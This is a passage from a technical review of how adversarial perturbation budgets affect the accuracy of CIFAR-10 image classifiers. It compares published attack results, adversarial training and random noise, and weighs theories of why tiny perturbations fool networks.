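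| Attack on a network that the attacker can't query | Transfer attack | Similar training data | Training a substitute, with no queries to the target |

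## How far accuracy falls at each budget

An undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet loses almost all of its accuracy by the time the budget reaches 4/255, and a well-run attack at the standard 8/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. Dong and colleagues made the most complete comparison of attacks on one such network, a ResNet-56 with 92.6% clean accuracy, using all 10,000 test images.

### One ResNet-56 under eleven attacks

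For each attack, Dong and colleagues report the accuracy at 8/255 and the median across test images of the smallest perturbation that caused an error. They give the medians to three decimal places on the 0-to-1 scale. The table shows them converted to 255ths.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Median smallest perturbation (255ths) | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Weights | 1.3 | 21.6 |
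| BIM | Weights | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Momentum method | Weights | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepFool | Weights | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| NES | Class scores | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SPSA | Class scores | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| NATTACK | Class scores | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | Substitute network | 17.1 | 72.9 |
| BIM | Substitute network | 12.5 | 70.3 |
| Momentum method | Substitute network | 13.3 | 71.5 |
| Diverse-inputs method | Substitute network | 13.3 | 73.3 |

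The diverse-inputs method is the momentum method, except that it shrinks the image by a random amount and pads it back to full size before computing each gradient. This is meant to make the perturbation work on other networks.

The median smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, counting images the network already gets wrong as zero. Under BIM, accuracy starts at 92.6%, falls to 50% at about 0.5/255 and reaches zero by 8/255. Under FGSM, it falls to 50% at about 1.3/255 but is still 21.6% at six times that budget.

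Rounding makes the small medians imprecise. A printed 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, so BIM's median is between 0.38/255 and 0.64/255. The medians still distinguish the attacks better than the accuracies at 8/255, which are the same for six of the seven attacks made directly on the ResNet-56. NES needs about twice the budget of NATTACK to fool half of the images. NATTACK's median matches BIM's to three decimal places, although NATTACK uses only the class scores.

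Transfer attacks can make the undefended ResNet-56 look as robust as a PGD-trained network. On BIM images made on the TRADES substitute, it was about as accurate as the PGD-trained network, which kept 70.2% accuracy. When BIM had access to each network's weights, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the undefended network and 48.3% for the PGD-trained one.

### Building the curves

FGSM, BIM and the query attacks require a preset budget, so Dong and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest budget that succeeds on each image. Accuracy at any ε is then the share of images whose smallest successful budget is larger than ε, so accuracy can't rise as ε increases.

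Running a separate attack at each budget can produce a curve in which accuracy rises with the budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks for reading paper ballots, reports an extreme case in which one network had zero accuracy at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. The attacker can replace any image with any other at 255/255, so the true accuracy there must also be zero, and the attack must have failed. This failure would not show in a curve based on the smallest budget that fools the network on each image, because accuracy on such a curve can never rise with the budget.

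Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries, with the budget fixed at 8/255. They argue that a network that takes 100 steps to break is more resistant than one that takes ten, even if both eventually fall to zero accuracy.

The estimate of robust accuracy at a given budget is the level where accuracy stops falling as the attack takes more steps. The number of steps needed to reach that level measures how much computation the attack requires. For Mądry and colleagues' simple undefended ResNet, seven steps of PGD caused almost all of the drop in accuracy.

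### Other undefended networks

At 8/255, accuracy falls to zero for both RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 and MadryLab's undefended ResNet-50. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark mainly about random noise, reports the same result for a ResNet-18. But the undefended ResNet-18 in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) still had about 5% accuracy.

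Small budgets have far fewer measurements. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, covers five budgets from 1/255 to 3/255, but for a plain convolutional network instead of a ResNet. The table lists these results with those of Redgrave and Czajka and of Mądry and colleagues. All figures are percentages of test images, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

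| Undefended network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Redgrave and Czajka | 91.67 | 39.15 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.00 | AutoAttack |
| ResNet-56, Dong and colleagues | 92.6 | – | – | – | 0.0 | BIM, 20 steps of 0.15ε |
| WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench | 94.78 | – | – | – | 0.0 | AutoAttack |
| ResNet-50, MadryLab | 95.25 | – | – | – | 0.00 | PGD, 100 steps of 0.025ε |
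| ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues | 94.85 | – | – | – | 0.0 | AutoAttack, budget probably 0.03 |
| Simple ResNet, Mądry and colleagues | 92.7 | – | – | – | 0.8 | PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 |
| Wide ResNet, Mądry and colleagues | 95.2 | – | – | – | 3.5 | PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 |
| ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues | 92.24 | – | – | – | 5.27 | PGD, 10 steps of 0.1ε |
| Convolutional network, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* | 89.2 | 55.6 | 21.2 | – | – | The better of PGD and FAB, 100 restarts each, first 1,000 test images |

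Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18 is the only ResNet in the table with figures at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. A similar 18-layer network in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* has about 0.5% accuracy at 3/255, which is consistent with those figures. None of these sources gives a ResNet's accuracy at 0.5/255. The closest evidence is the median for the ResNet-56, which implies about 50% accuracy near that budget.

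Most of the ResNets have accuracy at or very near zero at 8/255, and the exceptions are probably due to weak attacks. Transferred images reduced Mądry and colleagues' wide network to 0.0%, so its 3.5% was an overestimate. Wang and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, which total only ε, so a pixel value that changes direction may not reach the limit. With these steps, BIM and the momentum method left 5.39% and 5.40% accuracy. Ten steps can be enough for a network of this type, since Zhang and colleagues found 0.01% accuracy after ten-step PGD. Running AutoAttack on Wang and colleagues' network would show whether any of its 5% accuracy remains under a stronger attack.

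Undefended networks differ much more at small budgets. The convolutional network's clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower than that of Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18, but at 1/255 it had 55.6% accuracy, compared with 39.15% for the ResNet-18. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about ±3 points, too small to explain the gap. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an undefended network loses accuracy, and results from one network are only a rough guide to another at these budgets.

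The table gives the convolutional network's accuracy under four attacks, and also shows how attack effort and budget interact. Each PGD run took 150 steps of size ε/10.

| Budget (255ths) | DeepFool | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 55.7 |
| 1.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 37.3 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| 2.5 | 26.4 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
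| 3 | 19.0 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

Restarts lowered accuracy by 0.5 points at 1/255 and by 2.1 points at 3/255. If restarts help most where many images are close to misclassification, as argued earlier, they should have helped more at 1/255, where the model still classifies over half of the images correctly. One possible reason they didn't is that the loss is closer to linear over such a small range, so a single run already finds nearly the best direction. At 3/255, switching to FAB had a larger effect than restarts, fooling another 3.2% of the images.

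MadryLab tested its undefended ResNet-50 against small perturbations only under the L2 norm. PGD left 7.34% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, 0.14% at 0.5 and 0.00% at 1.0. An L2 budget of 0.25 allows every perturbation within an L-infinity budget of about 1.15/255 (0.25/√3072), and many more. The network's true accuracy at that L-infinity budget could therefore be well above 7.34%, so the L2 figures can't replace the missing values in the L-infinity table.

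Some published results can't be plotted on the curve. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to 92.4% clean accuracy and attacked it at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. They report only the highest and lowest accuracy across that range, 49.39% and 23.20% for PGD, and do not give the step size or number of steps.

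Both ends of that range look wrong. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy should be at most 10%, but it stayed above 20% under PGD. Accuracy under random noise never exceeded 51.15%, even at a budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale. Noise that small should leave accuracy close to 92%, so something else in the evaluation, perhaps a difference in preprocessing, probably caused most of the drop in accuracy.

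### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy but makes accuracy fall much more slowly as the budget grows. The fairest comparisons use the same architecture with and without adversarial training. The CNN rows show the convolutional network from the FAB paper, the ResNet-18 rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the ResNet-50 rows come from MadryLab.

| Network | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
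|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 89.2 | 21.2 | – | – | – |
| CNN | Adversarial | 79.4 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 23.3 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.85 | – | – | 0.0 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 83.83 | – | – | 46.34 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 95.25 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 87.03 | – | – | 53.29 | 17.62 |

In these three pairs, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The adversarially trained CNN is already more accurate than the ordinary one at a budget of 1/255, where the ordinary CNN scores 55.6%, and it still scores 65.5% at 2/255. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was trained with a budget of 8/255, drops from 53.29% to 17.62% when the attacker's budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255.

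*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's 8/255 leaderboard with ordinary networks. The defended models averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower than that of ordinary networks, with gaps from 2.2 to 15.8 points, across the 41 models that had a published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture.

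In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.71%, achieved by a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it using 300 million synthetic images. When Bunzel counted the leaderboard's models in July 2026, the newest was from 2024.

Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the model's extra layers reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, so this model is second.

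Smaller networks are less accurate under attack. The best ResNet-18 that RobustBench lists without extra training data has 52.48% accuracy at 8/255. Another ResNet-18, trained with ten million synthetic images, reaches 55.54%, and a variant of the architecture trained with 100 million reaches 58.50%. These figures are fairer comparisons for an ordinary downloaded ResNet-18 than the 73.71% of a far larger network.

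On adversarially trained networks, the choice of attack still matters at 8/255. MadryLab's defended ResNet-50 kept 53.29% accuracy under MadryLab's 100-step PGD, but 49.25% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. The undefended version's accuracy doesn't reveal this difference between attacks, because even 20-step PGD reduces it to 0.00%.

Dong and colleagues tested several other defences with the same attacks they used on the ResNet-56. In the table, the medians are in units of 1/255 and the other figures are percentages of test images.

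| Network | Clean | Median under BIM | BIM at 8/255 | NATTACK at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same network with JPEG compression of its input | 80.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Three ResNet-110s trained to make diverse predictions | 94.1 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Network that averages its answers over random noise | 86.1 | 4.6 | 23.5 | 48.6 |
| ResNet trained for provable robustness at 2/255 | 66.3 | 4.1 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
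| Wide ResNet trained on PGD examples | 87.3 | 7.7 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Wide ResNet trained with TRADES | 84.9 | 9.4 | 56.8 | 55.8 |

BIM needs about 15 times as large a budget to halve the accuracy of the network trained on PGD examples as it does to halve the ResNet-56's. The medians are rounded, so the true ratio could be from 12 to 20.

JPEG compression appears to quadruple the budget that BIM needs, but NATTACK still reduces the network's accuracy to zero at 8/255. NATTACK's median budget for this network rounds to 0.000, below its median for the undefended ResNet-56. Compression prevents BIM from computing the exact gradient, so BIM had to use an approximation, while NATTACK needs no gradient. By contrast, BIM does more damage than NATTACK to the network that averages over noise, and NES leaves that network with 79.7% accuracy. Dong and colleagues think that random variation in the network's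 outputs makes NES's gradient estimates less accurate.

### Random noise within the same budget

Random noise lowers an undefended ResNet's accuracy far less than adversarial changes of the same size. Zhang and colleagues added uniform noise to CIFAR-10 images, drawing each pixel value's change independently from the range −γ to γ. They then measured how often a ResNet-18 still classified the images correctly, counting only those it had classified correctly without noise. The table compares ordinary training with training on noisy images and training on PGD examples.

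| Noise limit γ | In 255ths | Ordinary training | Trained on uniform noise | Trained on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 97.64 | 99.12 | 99.63 |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | 76.19 | 90.92 | 97.89 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 61.65 | 82.32 | 96.59 |
| 0.12 | 30.6 | 47.07 | 70.48 | 94.85 |

At a limit of 0.03, random noise changed the ordinary network's correct answers 2.36% of the time, while AutoAttack changed all of them. For 89.82% of the correctly classified images, the network kept the right answer in at least 99% of random draws of noise. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists nearby.

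Uniform noise is typically smaller than an adversarial perturbation with the same limit, but this difference in size can't explain the results. An attack such as FGSM changes nearly every value by the full limit, whereas the root-mean-square change from uniform noise with limit γ is only γ/√3. At γ = 0.08, that is about 11.8/255, which is more than any attack with a budget of 8/255 can produce, yet the ordinary network still kept 76.19% of its correct answers.

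The ordinary network gets half of these images wrong when the random noise limit reaches about 30/255. Under attack, Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18 fell below 50% accuracy at less than 1/255, and the ResNet-56 did so at about 0.5/255. These are different networks, but the results suggest that random noise needs 30 to 60 times the budget of an attack to reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

Training on uniform noise makes a model more resistant to noise but not to attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way, and its accuracy was 94.17% on clean images but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Training on PGD examples gave 46.34% under AutoAttack and did better than noise training at every noise limit in the table.

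The adversarially trained network's advantage under noise is partly a result of the scoring, which leaves out images that each network got wrong before noise was added. Its clean accuracy is 83.83%, compared with 94.85% for the ordinary ResNet-18. Multiplying each network's score by its clean accuracy gives the share of all test images it classified correctly both before and after the noise. At a limit of 0.03, or about 8/255, this share is about 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, so the ordinary network is the more accurate choice for someone worried only about random noise of that size. At 0.08, the shares are 72.3% and 82.1%.

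## Why a larger budget makes attacks more effective

A larger budget gives the attacker more images to choose from and removes none, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. This holds for every classifier, defended or not. Between two budgets, accuracy drops by the share of images whose minimum perturbation, r, is above the smaller budget and no higher than the larger one. Accuracy measured with a particular attack can still rise, because an attack such as FGSM can overshoot the misclassified images.

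This argument doesn't determine how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. It would hold even for a network that kept 92% accuracy up to 7/255 and dropped to zero at 8/255. The volume of the allowed region is also a poor guide to the rate. Doubling ε multiplies that volume by up to 2³⁰⁷², roughly 10⁹²⁵, yet random noise of up to 8/255 changes only about 2% of an undefended ResNet's correct predictions. The rate depends on how far an attacker can move the logits within a given budget, and at small budgets the gradient determines that distance.

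### How fast the loss rises and the margin falls

Under the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε|gᵢ| for each pixel value, so the total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients (the L1 norm, ‖g‖₁). *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that the best attack of size ε under an Lp norm raises the loss by about ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This means q is 1 for an L-infinity attack and 2 for an L2 attack. Doubling the budget doubles the rise in the loss, provided the gradient stays about the same across the allowed region.

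To test whether this first-order effect matters in practice, they trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using different training methods that included adversarial training and direct penalties on the size of the gradient. They then ran PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. The average L1 norm of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of the training method. Penalising the gradient also protected against PGD about as well as adversarial training did. If PGD relied mainly on curvature in the loss, penalising the gradient at the original image should have helped much less.

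The loss is an awkward quantity for predicting errors, because it curves sharply when the network is confident, even if the logits change in a straight line. The logit margin is better. Let m be the margin of an image and w the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel values. By the same reasoning, the lowest margin an attacker can reach is about

m − ε‖w‖₁,

and the network starts to misclassify the image at

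ε ≈ m/‖w‖₁.

This is also DeepFool's first estimate of the distance to a class boundary.

If an image has a margin of 6 and the margin's gradient has an average absolute value of 1 over the 3,072 pixel values, then ‖w‖₁ is 3,072, and the margin reaches zero at ε = 6/3,072 = 0.00195, or about 0.5/255. Changing one pixel value by that amount moves the margin by only about 0.002. The attack works because the attacker chooses the signs of all 3,072 changes so that their effects add up.

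If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel. When every gradient entry has size 1, the total effect of random ±ε changes averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε√3072, or about 55ε. At ε = 0.5/255, the standard deviation is 0.11, less than a fiftieth of the margin, and half of the random patterns raise the margin.

| Budget (255ths) | Lowest margin an attacker can reach | Typical change from random signs |
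|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | ±0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | ±0.11 |
| 1 | −6.0 | ±0.22 |
| 2 | −18.1 | ±0.43 |
| 8 | −90.4 | ±1.74 |

The budget would have to be about 28/255, 55 times what the attacker needs, for the typical random change to equal the margin of 6. The noise experiments described earlier gave a ratio of 30 to 60. The close match is partly luck, because those experiments used uniform noise and the linear approximation is doubtful at such large changes. Still, it suggests that cancellation accounts for most of the difference between noise and attacks.

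The same image shows why the loss is misleading. With two classes, a margin of 6 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.0025. The linear estimate of the loss from the gradient at that point is about 0.017 for a budget of 0.5/255. The actual loss at that budget is about 0.7, 40 times higher, because the margin has fallen to zero. The linear estimate of the margin is accurate over the whole range.

Real margins also curve as the perturbation grows, and the bottom rows of the table show only that the attacker has far more budget than necessary. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested the linear estimate on the MNIST test set of handwritten digits. For each image, they compared the budget predicted to cause an error with the budget that actually caused one. The two agreed closely for images that needed a small budget and less well for those that needed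 a large one. Attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet succeed on most images with a budget of about 1/255 or less, so the estimate should be most useful in the range where most of the accuracy is lost.

### From one image to the whole curve

The budget needed to make the model misclassify an image depends on the image's margin m. If ‖w‖₁ is 3,072 for all images, those with margins of 1, 3, 6 and 10 are misclassified at budgets of about 0.08/255, 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 0.83/255, respectively. The shape of the accuracy-budget curve therefore depends on how many images have each value of m/‖w‖₁.

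Cubuk and colleagues found a simple pattern at the start of the curve. They define adversarial error as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, and at small budgets it follows a power law:

adversarial error ≈ A × ε^B.

The constant A differs between networks, but the exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, an L2 version of FGSM, and PGD. For a 32-layer ResNet with 92.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, B was 0.99 under FGSM, up to a budget of 1/255. With that exponent, doubling the budget multiplies the lost accuracy by 1.99. If an attack at 0.1/255 lowered such a network's accuracy by 8 percentage points, an attack at 0.2/255 would lower it by about 16.

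The exponent hardly changed across very different networks. It was between 0.9 and 1.1 for ImageNet classifiers at budgets below 0.2/255, including some trained on adversarial examples. Linear, fully connected and convolutional classifiers on MNIST had exponents between 0.9 and 1.2. Even a network that had memorised randomly shuffled MNIST labels had an exponent of 1.2 on its training images.

Cubuk and colleagues derive an exponent of 1 in three steps.

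1. Sort the logits of a correctly classified image from largest to smallest, and let Δ be the gap between the top two. While the perturbation is small, each logit changes in proportion to ε, so the gap closes at a constant rate. Call that rate c. The second class overtakes the first when ε = Δ/c.
2. Replace each image's own c by the average over all images, and ignore the lower-ranked classes. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at budgets below 50/255, the second-ranked class was the first to overtake. The adversarial error is then roughly the share of images with Δ ≤ cε.
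3. Suppose the logits are independent draws from one distribution. For the top two to be within a small distance Δ of each other, the second has to land in an interval of width Δ just below the first. The chance of that is proportional to Δ, so the share of images with Δ ≤ cε is proportional to ε.

For the third-ranked logit to be within Δ of the first, two logits have to fall in that interval, and the chance of this is proportional to Δ². An attack that pushes towards a lower-ranked class should therefore become more effective slowly at first, then faster as the budget grows. This fits the reported exponents of between 1.8 and 2.5 for attacks that pushed each image towards its least likely class.

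A trained network's logits are correlated, so the independence assumption is false, but the result doesn't require it. The exponent is 1 for any population whose density of gaps is positive and roughly constant near zero, and Cubuk and colleagues measured such a density for every network and dataset they tried.

A small calculation shows both the nearly straight start of the curve and its later flattening. If ten logits are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the top two are within Δ of each other with probability 1 − (1 − Δ)¹⁰. This probability is 9.6% for Δ = 0.01 and 18.3% for Δ = 0.02, so doubling a small gap nearly doubles the share of images within it. Doubling Δ from 0.2 to 0.4 only raises the share from 89.3% to 99.4%, because few images have a gap larger than 0.2.

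Measured curves on CIFAR-10 bend in the same way. The plain convolutional network in the FAB paper lost 33.6 points of accuracy at 1/255 and 68.0 at 2/255, about twice as much. The curve for Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-18 bent sooner, with a loss of 52.5 points at 1/255 and 85.2 at 2/255, because the loss could not exceed the network's starting accuracy of 91.67%.

The levelling-off at large budgets suggests to Cubuk and colleagues that small and large budgets may involve two distinct mechanisms, partly because training on one-step adversarial examples helped ImageNet networks at large budgets but not appreciably below 0.2/255. A second mechanism seems unnecessary to explain the levelling-off in an undefended network. The curve has to flatten near zero accuracy because almost no correct answers are left, and if an FGSM curve flattens well above zero, it is usually because FGSM overshoots.

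### Why such a small budget is enough

The estimate r ≈ m/‖w‖₁ implies that the minimum perturbation r is tiny if the margin m is small or the gradient norm ‖w‖₁ is large. Researchers disagree about which of these needs explaining and what causes it.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the oldest explanation still in use, which is that many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size a, an L-infinity attack with budget ε can change its output by εan. This change grows with n even when the budget per pixel value stays fixed. They argued that networks are linear enough to have the same weakness. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the calculation as the cleanest reason to think that adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

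Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate, arguing that vulnerability should grow with the square root of the number of inputs. Designers usually give a layer with d inputs random initial weights of typical size 1/√d, so that the signal stays about the same size as it passes through the network. The absolute values of d such weights add up to about √d, which gives the square-root growth. The researchers proved this for a wide class of networks before training. Their theorems don't cover networks with residual connections, but they expect the same principles to apply there.

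In one experiment, CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and a convolutional network with the same number of parameters was trained at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times larger at 256 pixels per side than at 32. Vulnerability to PGD with a budget of about 0.2/255 increased along with the gradient norm.

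Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, kept the network fixed and limited the attacker instead. For each image they picked a random subset of the pixel values and let PGD change only those. If the attacker controls k of n values, the part of ‖w‖₁ within reach is on average (k/n)‖w‖₁, so success should depend on the product

ε × k/n.

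The success curves for different subset sizes almost coincided when plotted against that product. This held for a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST. In the example above, an attacker who could change only 307 of the 3,072 values would need a budget of about 5/255 instead of 0.5/255. Under an L2 limit, the factor is √(k/n), which also matched the results.

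This is good evidence that an attack's power comes from adding up many small effects. It is weaker evidence that high-dimensional inputs make networks vulnerable, because Godfrey and colleagues varied how much of the input the attacker controlled, not the size of the input. Any network with a roughly linear response would give the same trade-off, whatever made its gradients large.

One objection is to the assumption of linearity itself. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, are made of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these pieces along straight lines through the input space and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. The FGSM direction also crossed significantly more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the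 linear explanation.

That conclusion is too strong. Counting the segments shows that the network isn't exactly linear between the two images, but it doesn't measure how much the slope changes, and a curve made of a hundred short segments can still be nearly straight. The agreement between gradient norms and measured vulnerability suggests that the slope doesn't change much at small budgets.

Adversarial training produces networks with the same architecture and the same 3,072 inputs but much larger minimum perturbations. Linearity and dimension cannot be the whole cause of the vulnerability if they stay the same while it changes. A network trained on enlarged images could also average each block of copied pixels and be no more vulnerable than before, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size. Having many inputs makes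 large gradients possible, and ordinary training does little to prevent them.

Other arguments rely on high dimensionality without assuming linearity. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point in a region that fills less than half the space lies close to the region's boundary, so small changes should push most images across some class boundary. The theorems apply only if each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images.

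*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several sizes, which changed the number of inputs but kept the content the same. When perturbations were measured in L2, attacks became easier as resolution increased, for every type of network tested. But the classes also became more tightly concentrated, which breaks the theorems' assumption. The paper leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the networks themselves cause the effect.

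Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the regions that networks assign to each class. They started from random noise, changed it until the network gave some class a probability above 90%, and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. They argue that if a class region extends in nearly every direction, every image must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose class regions extended in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy.

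The correlation is informative, but the distances don't yet explain perturbations this small. In the simplified model, where each class region is an ellipsoid, the squared L2 distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, more than 60 times the distance of about 0.11 produced by changing every pixel value by 0.5/255. The samples also begin as noise that varies in every direction, so measuring a high dimension may partly repeat the finding that any starting image has a confident example of every class nearby.

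Cubuk and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the many images whose top two logits are close together, which they describe as an inherent uncertainty in the networks' predictions. They reject dimension and depth as the cause because the power law also appears in linear models, in small networks and in networks trained on shuffled labels.

Their evidence supports a claim about the exponent, which describes how the error grows with ε, but it doesn't justify rejecting dimension as an explanation. Dimension could still affect the constant A, which determines how soon the error becomes large. In their derivation, A includes the rate c at which the attack closes the gap, and c can depend on the number of inputs. Near ties also can't account for the middle of the curve. The undefended ResNet-56 misclassifies about half of the test images once ε reaches 0.5/255, and a network with over 92%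 clean accuracy is unlikely to be nearly undecided about all of them.

They tried to widen the gaps by adding a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions. Accuracy under white-box attacks improved, and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 kept its clean accuracy of 94%, but accuracy under black-box attacks did not improve significantly. These results are consistent with the training having mostly made the gradients less useful to the attacker. The size of a gap also means little unless it is compared with the gradient. Multiplying every logit by 10 makes both the gaps and the gradients ten times larger, so every minimum perturbation stays the same.

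*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango et al., 2021) provides the most direct evidence against the idea that near ties between logits cause vulnerability. It compared ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had much smaller gaps between their two largest logits, with the distribution peaking at zero and few gaps above five. Yet they kept 41.5% accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack, while the ordinary networks kept 0.00%.

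Within an adversarially trained network, however, images with large gaps were much more likely to remain correctly classified under attack. Both findings follow from r ≈ m/‖w‖₁. The margin m helps determine which images a given network misclassifies first as the budget grows, but differences between networks can come mainly from the gradient w.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary training produces such large gradients because sensitivity to tiny patterns helps the network classify ordinary images. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the true class, and robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation. Training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up faint patterns that people never notice,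 and an attacker can reverse those patterns with a small budget.

In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class, so a person might see a clear picture of a dog labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test set, with its correct labels. The new network scored 63.3%, when it should have scored about 10% if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network.

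A harder version of the experiment moved every class to a fixed different class, so the visible content of each picture was consistently paired with a wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart.

Fragile features also explain why attacks transfer between separately trained networks, which can learn the same patterns from the same data. But the experiment shows only that some adversarial examples use such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that a new network could not learn to generalise from.

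Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both results. Training on ordinary relabelled adversarial images gave 62.0% test accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed shifts. When they designed the perturbations not to affect other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. They call these perturbations "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

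They then measured how the mix changes with the budget. They attacked a ResNet-50 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and showed each successful adversarial image to four more ResNet-50s, identical except for their random starting weights. Each image gets a score based on how far the perturbation moved the four networks' average output. A score of 1 means the output moved as far as it would between unmodified images of the original and target classes, and a score near 0 means it hardly moved.

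| Budget (255ths) | Successful images scoring below 0.01 | Successful images scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Most of the attacks that succeeded at 1/255 barely affected the other networks, while nearly all of those that succeeded at 8/255 affected them too. A larger budget therefore adds successful attacks and also lets the attacker change patterns that many networks share. Crawford and colleagues estimate that changing these patterns takes an average budget of 0.013 (about 3.3/255) on an ordinary network and about 13/255 on an adversarially trained one.

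If that estimate is right, fragile features can't explain why an undefended ResNet misclassifies half of the images at a budget of about 0.5/255. But the method probably overstates the budget, because it uses gradients from the four other networks to attack the original one. The scores may also be biased at small budgets. A perturbation that only just pushes an image over one network's decision boundary may shift the same shared feature in the others without changing their confident outputs much, and would then look like a bug.

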